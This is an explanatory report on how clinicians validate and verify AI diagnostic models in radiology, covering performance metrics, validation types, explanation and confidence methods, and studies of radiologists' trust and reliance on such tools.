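# What clinicians weigh when validating a diagnostic model: performance, explanations and confidence estimates

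## How a diagnostic model is validated

A diagnostic model is a computer program that estimates, from data about a patient, whether a disease is present. In radiology, the branch of medicine that uses X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound, those data are mostly images. Most newer models are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until its outputs match the known diagnoses of past scans, so developers do not write rules for recognising a tumour or a bleed. The trained model can be very accurate, but nobody can tell from those numbers why it flagged one scan and not another. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use artificial intelligence (AI), 1,059 of them for radiology (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357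 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

Validation is checking whether a diagnostic model is good enough to use, as a hospital would before buying one. Verification is checking whether a particular output is right, as a radiologist would when the model flags a nodule on a patient's chest X-ray. Surveys of doctors often conflate the two, which makes the answers hard to interpret, because evidence that helps greatly with one question may be almost useless for the other. For example, if a model was right for 95 of the last 100 patients, that is a decent reason to install it, but it doesn't help the radiologist work out whether the model is wrong about today's patient.

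Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, describe validation as establishing that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data were used to develop it. The term can be confusing because machine-learning researchers tune a model on a "validation set" and measure its performance on a "test set", as *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* points out. In medical usage, only measuring performance on the test set counts as validation.

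### What the performance figures measure

Most models give each scan a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a scan is flagged. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag.

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 scans from a population in which 2% of people have the disease (the prevalence). Twenty patients are ill, and the model catches 18 of them. The other 980 are well, but a tenth of them, 98 people, set off an alarm anyway. That makes 116 alarms, of which 18 are right: about 15%. This last figure is the positive predictive value, the chance that a patient with an alarm really has the disease. As a formula:

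positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the numbers above, the positive predictive value, the chance that a patient with an alarm is ill, is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or 15.5%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a patient without an alarm is well, is 882 out of 884, or 99.8%. In a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, the same model raises 180 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 scans, so 69% of its alarms are right. A radiologist in the low-prevalence setting will still find that most alarms are wrong, and may reasonably be unsure what the advertised 90% measures.

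Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is misleading here. The example model is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right for 980 but miss all 20 who have the condition. The clinicians' guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* gives the same reason for distrusting accuracy whenever a condition is rare.

Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, so researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold chosen. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and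 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't show whether the scores make sense. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, even though a woman at extreme risk would then appear to need no major surgery. They conclude that no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful".

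Usefulness depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a missed disease, and that is a medical judgement. For ADNEX a common threshold is 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting a measure that includes this trade-off, such as net benefit:

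net benefit = true alarms ÷ patients − (false alarms ÷ patients) × (threshold ÷ (1 − threshold))

Two hospitals can correctly reach opposite decisions from the same performance figures if they differ in how many false alarms they would accept per case found. In the example with 18 true and 98 false alarms, a hospital that would accept nine (a threshold of 10%) gets a net benefit of 0.018 − 0.098 ÷ 9, or about +0.007. A hospital that would accept only four (a threshold of 20%) gets 0.018 − 0.098 ÷ 4, or about −0.007, and would do better to ignore the alarms.

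### Internal, external and prospective validation

All these figures depend on which patients researchers use to test the model, and they look best when those are the same patients used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death in hospital from 14 variables, ten of which were noise, on samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients. The AUROC was 0.815 with all the data, but with small samples, tested on the same patients, it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The models had overfitted, meaning they had picked up chance patterns in the sample that would not recur in other patients.

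Internal validation guards against this by testing each version of the model on patients from the same source whose data were not used to build it. The simplest method is to hold back some patients at random, but Collins and colleagues advise against it because it wastes data when there are few patients and adds little when there are many. They prefer cross-validation, which rebuilds the model repeatedly on different portions of the data and tests each version on the patients left out, or bootstrapping, which uses random resamples to estimate how much the model's measured performance is overstated.

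Internal validation cannot reveal whether a model depends on something that all the patients at one hospital share, such as the make of scanner. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, lists several models that had learned to depend on such features. Some pneumonia models relied on signs that a portable machine had taken the X-ray, presumably because the sickest patients cannot leave their beds. Models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. This is usually called shortcut learning.

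In external validation, researchers test the finished model on patients from another hospital or a later period. Results usually get worse. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review from 2022, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports on a study by Yu, Mohajer and Eng of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology. More than 80% did worse on outside data, 24% of them substantially. The average loss is modest, but a buyer can't assume it will apply to a particular model, because some lose much more.

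External validation can also miss a model's flaws. If doctors at the second hospital also treat collapsed lungs with drains, a model that detects drains will pass there too, and then fail on the untreated patients for whom an alarm would matter most. External datasets are also often chosen because they were available. Collins and colleagues call it "arguably misleading" to describe a model as validated just because a validation study has been done. Performance varies between places and over time, so no study can show that a model is valid everywhere.

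For prospective validation, researchers fix the model first and then run it on new patients as they arrive, including those with blurred images or incomplete records that a tidy archive may leave out. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, notes that recruiting patients prospectively does not by itself make a test independent, since developers can use those same patients to build the model. If the model runs in the background and the radiologist never sees its output, the test measures the model's errors but not how the radiologist would have responded to them.

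Few products have been validated this way. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed the public summaries of 717 radiology devices. Thirty-three (5%) had prospective testing, and 56 (8%) had a test that included a human operator. Six had both, along with clinical testing. Of all the AI devices they counted, in radiology and elsewhere, 97% reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

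Abulibdeh and colleagues searched a public registry for trials and found even less evidence, with trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices. Across all specialties, three of 1,357 devices had a trial that measured patient outcomes, such as survival. Both counts come from public documents. The true figures are probably higher, since some manufacturers have surely done testing that they did not disclose, but radiologists cannot weigh unpublished evidence.

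### How software produces an explanation

With so little testing of the model to go on, clinicians understandably want explanations of its predictions. From here on, "explanation" means anything presented with a prediction to show why the model made it. Four kinds matter in radiology.

A heat map, or saliency map, is a colour overlay on the parts of the image that supposedly influenced the prediction. *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Reyes, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to compute one. The first works backwards through the network to find how strongly the output responds to each part of the image. The second alters parts of the image one after another and records how much the output changes. A marked region is a box or outline around the suspected finding, usually produced by a network trained on images in which radiologists had drawn such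 outlines. An example-based, or prototype-based, explanation is a typical or similar image with the same diagnosis, which the software finds by comparing its internal numerical summary of the new scan with those of stored cases. A written reason is a sentence or paragraph that a language model, trained on paired images and text, generates alongside the diagnosis.

Any of these explanations can look right and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is the degree to which it fits what a clinician would expect. For example, a model looking for a collapsed lung might rely on a chest drain in the image. A heat map that highlights the drain is then faithful but implausible, and it helps the radiologist by showing what the model relied on. A map that highlights the lung edge instead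 is more worrying, because the radiologist can't tell it from a faithful one by looking at it. Heat maps in particular have a poor record on faithfulness. Written reasons carry the same risk, since a fluent account of how one might reach a diagnosis may not describe how the model reached it.

Researchers rarely check how good a model's explanations are. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one of the 179 used a formal measure of explanation quality.

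Validation and verification also call for different kinds of explanation. Reyes and colleagues separate global methods, which summarise the patterns that drive a model's predictions over a whole set of images, from local methods, which explain a single prediction. A global analysis suits validation because it might show that a model responds to drains in general. A local explanation, such as the heat map on a radiologist's screen, can raise a doubt about today's patient, but someone would have to look at a great many heat maps to judge the model.

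### Where a confidence estimate comes from

A confidence estimate is a number or label that indicates how certain a model's output is for one case. The easiest to obtain is the raw output score, the number between 0 and 1 that is compared with the alarm threshold. It measures how strongly the model favours a diagnosis, but a network can strongly favour a wrong one, especially on an image unlike anything in its training data.

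Other methods measure disagreement between predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs the same scan through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks separately and compare their answers. Suppose five runs on one scan give 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, and five runs on another give 0.55, 0.70, 0.83, 0.98 and 0.99. Both average 0.81, but the wide spread on the second scan suggests that its average is unreliable. Both techniques mainly detect uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. They are less good at detecting uncertainty that comes from the image itself, such as a shadow too faint for any reader to be sure of.

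Conformal prediction produces a list of diagnoses instead of a number. The developers run the model on, say, 1,000 scans that have known diagnoses and were not used in training, and record the score it gives each true diagnosis. They then find the cut-off that about 900 of those scores reach, say 0.15. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis that scores at least 0.15. If pneumonia gets 0.55, heart failure 0.30 and cancer 0.10, the list is pneumonia and heart failure. Lists made this way will include the true diagnosis for about 90% of patients, provided that the new patients resemble those in the 1,000 scans. The 90% is an average over all patients and may not hold for a particular group, such as those with a rare disease. A long list indicates that the model is uncertain.

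A model's stated probabilities are useful only if they match how often the disease is actually present. This match is called calibration. If a model gives 100 scans an 80% chance of disease and another 100 a 10% chance, it is perfectly calibrated when the disease is present in 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. If the real counts are 60 and 30, the total is still the 90 cases that the model predicted, so a check of the overall average finds no error. But patients given an 80% chance really have a 60% chance, and those given 10% really have 30%. The estimates are too extreme at both ends, which is a typical result of overfitting. A calibration plot, which graphs observed frequency against stated risk, makes this error easy to see.

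Collins and colleagues observe that when a model performs poorly on new patients, its calibration is more likely to have worsened than its discrimination, which is its ability to rank ill people above healthy ones. A hospital can therefore buy a model that still ranks its patients well but gives them the wrong probabilities of illness.

### When the reader and the model disagree

A model that performs well and gives accurate confidence estimates must still improve radiologists' decisions. Researchers test this in a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians read a fixed set of images under different conditions, such as alone and then with the model's output. They often also ask clinicians how much they trust the model. This reported trust can differ from reliance, which is how much clinicians actually follow the model's output.

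The informative cases are those in which the reader's first reading differs from the model's advice. If the question is whether a disease is present, one of the two must be right, and the reader can switch to the model's answer or keep the first reading, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reader switches to the model's answer | Reader keeps the first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, first reading wrong | Right answer: the advice corrected an error | Wrong answer: under-reliance |
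| Model wrong, first reading right | Wrong answer: over-reliance | Right answer: the reader resisted bad advice |

Reliance is appropriate when the reader ends up in one of the table's two cells with right answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a score for each row. Relative AI reliance is the share of top-row cases in which the reader switched to the AI's answer, and relative self-reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which the reader kept their own.

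*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) stresses that when the reader and the model agree from the start, their agreement doesn't show whether the reader relied on the model. The reader may have weighed the advice or never looked at it. An experiment therefore has to record the reader's own judgement before the advice appears. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), researchers can also use that record to calculate how well an ideal combination of the reader's and the model's judgements would have performed, and compare the reader's actual performance with that.

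Counting how often readers agree with the model does not show whether an explanation helps them, because agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a reader and a model disagree on 40 cases, and each is right in 20. At first the reader switches to the model's answer half the time in each group, and finishes with 10 + 10 = 20 right answers. The hospital then adds a persuasive display, and the reader switches three quarters of the time in each group. Agreement with the model rises from 20 cases to 30, but the reader still has only 15 + 5 = 20 right answers. Had the model been right in only 12 of the 40 disagreements, the same change would have cut the right answers from 20 to 16.

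*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which a model is right two thirds of the time and people follow its advice two thirds of the time. Even at this fixed rate of following, people could be right every time if they reject only wrong advice, or just one time in three if they reject only correct advice.

In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw AI advice in displays of differing richness, and the advice was correct on 75% of trials. Between two of those displays, the rate at which participants followed correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They were more willing to follow the AI with the second display, but no better at telling when they should. Weighting these rates by how often the advice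 was correct shows that the share of good decisions still rose, from about 62% to 67%, but only because the AI was right most of the time. If it had been right on half the trials, the same rates would give about 56% for both displays.

A radiologist working with a model could still outperform either alone. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) explains that this should be possible because people tend to miss things when tired or distracted, while models tend to fail on unfamiliar images or for lack of clinical context, so their errors only partly overlap. To benefit, the radiologist has to know whether to trust the model or their own judgment in a given case, and the dispute over explanations is largely about whether they help with that.

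### Whether to require explanations

Some argue that validation should rest mainly on thorough performance testing. Medicine already uses some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody understands their mechanism, and people who hold this view would accept models on the same basis. Babic and colleagues add in a 2021 article that explanations constructed after the fact give people a false impression of understanding the model better, which they call "ersatz understanding". Health Exec reported on the article in *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 paper on clinical decision support software, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

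Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued more specifically in 2021 that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's behaviour in general but do not help with an individual patient, because users too often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition. In this report's terms, explanations may serve validation but not verification. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), the source of this summary, opposes their view. It discusses seven such criticisms and rejects the conclusion that the field should give up on explanations.

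Cinà and colleagues see explanations as a complement to testing, not a replacement for it. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and go out of date, so it makes sense to discard a clinically implausible model before a trial starts. They think a diagnostic model is more like an X-ray machine than a drug. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, and those specialists know something about how the machine works and how it can fail. Clinicians who can see a model's reasons may also notice a failure that the original validation never covered.

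The case Cinà and colleagues make for explanations is weakest for medical images, which radiology depends on. They concede that a single pixel means nothing by itself. When a heat map highlights a kidney, the viewer cannot know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Their example of an explanation that works for one patient comes from health records, where software can single out a glucose level and a doctor can judge whether it should matter. Those who would rely on thorough testing instead also face a problem, because most products on sale have had very little of it. Building models whose workings people can follow from the start would avoid part of the disagreement. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* favours such models wherever they perform as well as opaque ones.

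The law has not settled the matter either. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. This requirement does not apply to AI inside medical devices until August 2028, and the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover medical devices. In the United States, software that analyses medical images must go through the FDA as a device whether or not it explains its output.

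## What radiologists say they weigh

Both sides in the dispute over explanations make claims about what clinicians need, and the simplest test is to ask clinicians. In an early study, *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for 45 to 60 minutes each. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department. None was a radiologist, and the models discussed would have used vital signs and triage notes, not images. But in both scenarios the interviewers described, the model contradicted the doctor. In intensive care, an alarm warned of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient whose doctor had not suspected one. In the emergency department, software classified a patient who seemed generally well as high-risk.

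When deciding whether to start using a tool, the doctors cared about familiar figures such as sensitivity and specificity. Whether they kept using it depended on how often it was right about their own patients, which gave them "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". They would accept lower accuracy if they knew where the model fell short and why.

Explanations mattered most to the doctors when they disagreed with the model. They wanted to know which measurements had driven the prediction so that they could compare them with their own assessment and justify their decision to patients and colleagues. They also regarded a certainty score as a sort of explanation, and suggested that the software should report a result only when it was very certain, because they already had too many alarms. Doctors with only minutes to act saw little appeal in being shown similar past patients.

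The interviews covered only ten doctors, all of whom already knew something about such tools, so they can't show how common these views are. But the doctors' answers distinguish three decisions that later questionnaires often combine: whether to adopt a tool, whether to keep using it, and how to respond when its result differs from their own.

### A survey of 46 radiologists and residents

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, asked similar questions of radiologists and radiology residents. They distributed a questionnaire through a university radiology department, with 30 questions, all but two of them multiple choice. The 46 respondents came from various hospitals in one metropolitan area and included 26 radiologists and 20 residents, who are doctors still training in radiology. They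 worked most often with CT and MRI images. Of the respondents, 52% had no significant experience with machine learning, and only a few had applied it in research or practice, so many were predicting what they would want from tools they had barely used.

Of the 46 radiologists, 43 wanted machine learning in their work, mainly to make it faster and more efficient. The tasks they picked most often were managing the workflow, doing routine and tedious diagnostic work, and flagging urgent findings. Very few wanted help diagnosing rare or difficult cases.

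The respondents said that when they evaluate a model's outputs, they consider its task performance first, its confidence in the result second and the quality of its explanations third. Most also called external validation (78%) and prospective validation (74%) crucial. Sivakumar and colleagues found that products were rarely tested prospectively, so few could meet the second demand. About 70% of respondents said that a model could enter the clinical workflow if it performed about as well as radiologists and met the respondents' other requirements.

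Ketabi and colleagues also asked radiologists why they want a model to be explainable. The most common reason was to have confidence and trust in using it. Other reasons were to understand and check the features behind an output, and to express a degree of certainty in the report sent to the patient's doctor.

The respondents preferred explanations similar to those they already give each other. When asked how they explain a diagnosis to colleagues, 44 of the 46 said they point to important features of the image. They likewise wanted a model's predictions to rest on clinically relevant features, and they wanted heat maps that show where those features are. Fifteen respondents consult similar past cases most of the time, and another 18 do so sometimes. The least popular option, which 33% chose, was the counterfactual explanation, an altered version of the image that would have led the model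 to a different answer.

### Residents and senior radiologists

Ketabi and colleagues compared the residents with the senior radiologists, who had more than ten years of experience. Seniors made up 30% of the sample, or 14 people. The other 12 radiologists do not appear as a separate group in these comparisons.

| | Residents (20) | Seniors (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Want the model to focus on relevant image features | 70% | 86% |
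| Want heat maps | 65% | 79% |
| Want output in terms of standard scoring systems | 0% | 86% |
| Worry about bias in the data or training | 45% | 86% |

The groups are so small that each senior accounts for seven percentage points, and the differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. The difference in the third row is harder to attribute to chance. Twelve of 14 seniors thought standard scoring systems were important for explainability, compared with none of the 20 residents. These systems are shared scales that radiologists use to grade what they see. For example, BI-RADS, the breast imaging reporting and data system, grades findings by how suspicious they are, so a model that reported its result as a BI-RADS score would be using terms every breast radiologist knows.

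Chance can't explain that gap, but experience alone probably doesn't either. Residents learn these scales during their training, so we would expect at least two or three of them to tick the box. The wording may be to blame, because the questionnaire offered "Standardized Radiological Terminology and Classification Systems", a label that someone who uses BI-RADS every week might not connect with it. Ketabi and colleagues call the result surprising and recommend that developers build such scores into their explanations. The idea is sensible, but researchers should repeat the question with a plainer label before treating the difference between generations as real.

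The difference over bias is more believable, though it too rests on small numbers (12 of 14 seniors against 9 of 20 residents). Bias here means unfairness that comes from a model's data or training, such as lower accuracy for some groups of patients. Radiologists who have used several generations of software may have seen more tools fail on patients unlike those described in the marketing material. Only half of the seniors thought that an explainable model would reveal such bias better, and the other half were unsure. If those doubts are justified, external validation on a varied group of patients would reassure seniors about bias more than any explanation would.

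### Necessary for trust but not for use

The most puzzling result concerns explanations. Of the 46 respondents, 42 said that explainability is necessary for trusting a model. Yet most also said that a model that consistently matches radiologists but does not provide explanations could still be incorporated into their workflow. Ketabi and colleagues had not expected this. At least 20 people must have given both answers, if "most" means at least 24 of the 46.

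One possible reason is that respondents could agree without giving anything up. Few people would object to explainability in principle, especially in a questionnaire about it. When respondents have to weigh it against performance, they give it up fairly readily, which would fit its third place in the ranking. If so, the 42 are very weak evidence of what radiologists would insist on when choosing a product.

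Another possibility is that radiologists can use a model without trusting it. The respondents mostly wanted help with routine work and urgent flags. A radiologist still reads a scan that software has moved to the top of the list, so an unexplained flag that is wrong wastes some time but need not harm the patient. Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine*, found this arrangement at a university hospital in Utrecht, where they interviewed ten radiologists and seven pathologists in 2020 and 2021. The radiologists had software that looked for pulmonary embolisms, blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. They considered it very accurate but still had to check what it found. Most of the doctors in both specialties saw themselves as the "final check", responsible for the diagnosis.

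The questions may also have mixed validation of a model with verification of a single output. Whether a model could enter the workflow is a question of validation, which can largely be answered with performance figures. The word "trust", however, may have made respondents think of judging one output for one patient's scan. The ranking is similarly ambiguous because it concerns how radiologists evaluate "outputs" but comes from a part of the questionnaire about model validation. Respondents who were thinking about buying software would naturally put performance first, while those thinking about a doubtful shadow on a scan might have answered differently. The philosophical paper *Critical Engagement* (2025) places the value of transparency in verification, where it helps practitioners decide whether to keep or change their own judgement.

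A model's overall performance has some bearing on who is right in a single disagreement. Suppose a radiologist is right about 90% of scans of a certain kind and a model about 95%, the question is a plain yes or no, and their errors are unrelated. The model is right and the radiologist wrong on 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of scans, and the reverse happens on 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. They disagree on 14% of scans, and the model is right in 9.5 ÷ 14, or 68%, of those disagreements. A radiologist who knew only these figures should side with the model every time, and would then be wrong in about a third of the disagreements. To do better, the radiologist needs information specific to each scan, which can come from a second look at the image or from a good confidence estimate or explanation.

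The respondents seem to have understood explainability broadly. Many said that a model would be more explainable if they had clear information about how developers prepared the data and trained it, or if users could correct its output. The information about data and training describes the whole model, and a hospital could obtain it before buying. The questionnaire did not treat confidence as a major form of explanation, although the doctors in Toronto had seen it as one. Ketabi and colleagues list this omission among the questionnaire's limitations. A respondent who would accept a model that "lacks explainability" may have been picturing one that still reports a confidence estimate.

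The second and third readings have the most support because they fit the tasks that respondents chose and, as described below, what they said they would do in a disagreement. The survey can't show which reading is right, and Ketabi and colleagues acknowledge that they asked too few questions about trust. Asking the same people to rank performance, confidence and explanations twice would help, once for choosing a product and once for assessing a patient when the model disagrees with them.

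### Whether explanations raise trust

If clinicians need explanations before they can trust a model, adding explanations should raise their trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed the evidence in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. They screened 778 articles from a March 2023 search and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations increased trust in five of the studies. In two, they could raise or lower it, depending on factors such as their clarity and complexity. The remaining three found no effect, although Rosenbacke and colleagues at one point describe one of the three as inconclusive.

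Five out of ten is a weak result, and the studies behind it ranged in size from two participants to 295. One used radiologists' confidence in classifying knee images as a stand-in for trust. Another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten.

Some of the favourable results also rest on clinicians' own opinions of how explanations affect them. In a study by Evans and colleagues, 70% of the pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who perceived results as more explainable were more inclined to trust and use AI. Gaube and colleagues instead showed X-rays with and without explanatory marks to 223 physicians, about half of them radiologists, and the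 marks made little or no difference to trust. Clinicians can sincerely believe that explanations raise their trust and still give much the same rating with or without them. The 42 respondents in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues were also giving an opinion about the effect of explanations, so their near-unanimity adds little evidence that the effect exists.

More trust would not necessarily be an improvement. Two of the studies in the review, both by Naiseh and colleagues, looked at decisions about cancer drugs. In one, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept a recommendation when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In the other, physicians and pharmacists often skipped the explanations because reading them slowed them down or seemed redundant. Some misunderstood the explanations or consulted them only to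 confirm what they already thought. These findings are a reason to be cautious when anyone promises to study an explanation carefully.

### What radiologists expect to do in a disagreement

Ketabi and colleagues asked radiologists what they would do if a model's diagnosis contradicted their own. Most said they would look for more information before deciding, rather than reject the diagnosis outright. Twenty-six respondents (16 residents and 10 seniors) said they would study the model's explanations. Many of the seniors would also ask colleagues or consult the literature, which was much less common among residents. Only three respondents said they would not trust the model's diagnosis at all.

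The residents' answer is slightly worrying because they have the least experience to draw on. If the explanation is the only further evidence they look at, they will see nothing that contradicts a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis. In a real hospital, though, a supervisor usually checks a resident's report, and the respondents may have assumed this when they answered.

### How three departments handled conflicting results

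Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists at work instead of asking them to predict their behaviour. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. They studied 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 cases, some with AI and some without, and conducted 33 interviews. Each department had a neural-network tool with good published results, and radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output. The two differed in most of the cases the researchers saw, and the tools did not explain their output.

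In the chest department, the software drew circles on CT scans around possible lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. It sometimes left out a nodule the radiologist had found, and more often circled something the radiologist had not. The radiologists investigated these disagreements by enlarging the area, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. They also scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. They regularly changed their minds after these checks. One doctor who saw three unexpected circles accepted two and rejected the third. When the software was down, another doctor messaged and then phoned a technician, put the case aside to wait, and only reluctantly finished it without the AI result.

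The breast department had a similar tool that marked suspicious places on mammograms, but its radiologists mostly dismissed the marks after a brief look. "I blow so many things off," one said. They each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Years of checking false alarms had convinced most of them that the tool added little.

In the children's department, radiologists estimated bone age from X-rays of the hand, which helps to show whether a child is growing normally. They compared each X-ray with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The software gave more precise ages than the book allows, such as "6 years 4 months", and nobody could tell how it arrived at them. In published tests, its judgements of normal or abnormal had matched those of specialists in over 95% of cases. When the software's age conflicted with their own,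 the radiologists checked the same X-ray against the same book again, learned nothing new and usually kept their first answer.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may explain the difference. The chest radiologists felt that their tool reduced their uncertainty because it picked out things they knew they could miss. The breast radiologists were under extreme time pressure. And a CT scan offers many ways to re-examine a suspicious spot, while a single X-ray of a hand offers hardly any. Published performance was good for all three tools, so it is not among these factors. Explanations don't fully account for the difference either. Both the chest and the breast software marked regions on the image, which is a limited explanation because it shows where a finding is but not why it is suspicious. Only the chest radiologists used these marks regularly. They were also under pressure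 to work quickly, but they had a practical way to check the output themselves and thought the tool was worth the extra time.

A leader of AI research at the hospital told the researchers that explanations were unnecessary "as long as you show users that the tool performs well". Lebovitz and colleagues disagree, because good published results did not persuade radiologists to accept any of the tools' results without question. They think explanations might let doctors use a conflicting result but would not guarantee it, since making sense of an explanation also takes time. The algorithm behind the bone-age tool could have produced heat maps, but the hospital had not implemented them, so it is unknown whether they would have helped in the department that most needed something to examine.

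Lebovitz and colleagues did not have the patients' long-term outcomes, so they can't say which department made better decisions. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore most of the marks. But the study does show that a questionnaire about attitudes might have predicted little about how radiologists used AI. Radiologists in all three departments were positive about adopting it and could well have given much the same answers.

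### When experience with false alarms sets in

In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) followed the introduction of a commercial chest CT tool at a large public hospital in Brisbane. They conducted 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers: 16 before the tool arrived, nine during the eight-week rollout and 18 afterwards. Staff turnover was high and few people gave more than one interview, so some of the change over time may come from interviewing different people.

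Before the rollout, the staff were curious and fairly optimistic. Trust then fell as the tool produced false findings and inconsistent results. One consultant complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel. After the rollout, some radiologists used it as a second check on complicated scans once they had done their own reading, and others ignored it. One consultant held back finished reports for hours in case the software delivered a late result. The doctors in Toronto had predicted something close to this in 2019, when they said that their own experience with a tool would decide whether they kept using it.

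Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, reports survey figures from a similar situation. Teleradiologists read scans sent from elsewhere, usually in large volumes and at speed. The 65 respondents worked for a national US practice and had access to an FDA-cleared tool that marks suspected bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. They could see these marks while reading.

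Half of the teleradiologists (50.8%) said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their own interpretation, while two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. These answers don't necessarily contradict the open-mindedness that Ketabi and colleagues recorded, because the questions differed. Most of Ketabi and colleagues' respondents said they would look for more information about a contradictory result, which they could do without trusting it. They were also imagining a model that came with explanations, while the teleradiologists were judging a particular product after using it. The 3.1% counts only those who agreed with the statement, so the rest include anyone who chose "neutral".

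Only 18.5% of the teleradiologists thought that product's false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 32.3% agreed that it correctly identified most bleeds. While 10.8% said it had reduced their reading time, 33.8% said the extra time they spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. In their comments, they blamed many of the false alarms on harmless calcium deposits and on streaks or blurring in the image. Some said the output arrived too late to be useful.

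Frequent false alarms can make it rational to distrust a conflicting result. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The radiologist alone would find 19 of the 20 bleeds and correctly clear 970 of the 980 healthy patients. The model would raise a false alarm for about 97 of those 970 patients and have a 90% chance of catching the bleed the radiologist missed. So when the model flags a bleed and the radiologist sees none, the model is right about once in 109 times. The odds are worse if the missed bleed is faint and hard for software to detect too. Trusting such alarms would be a mistake, but a radiologist who stopped looking at them would lose the model's only benefit in this example, the chance to catch the missed bleed.

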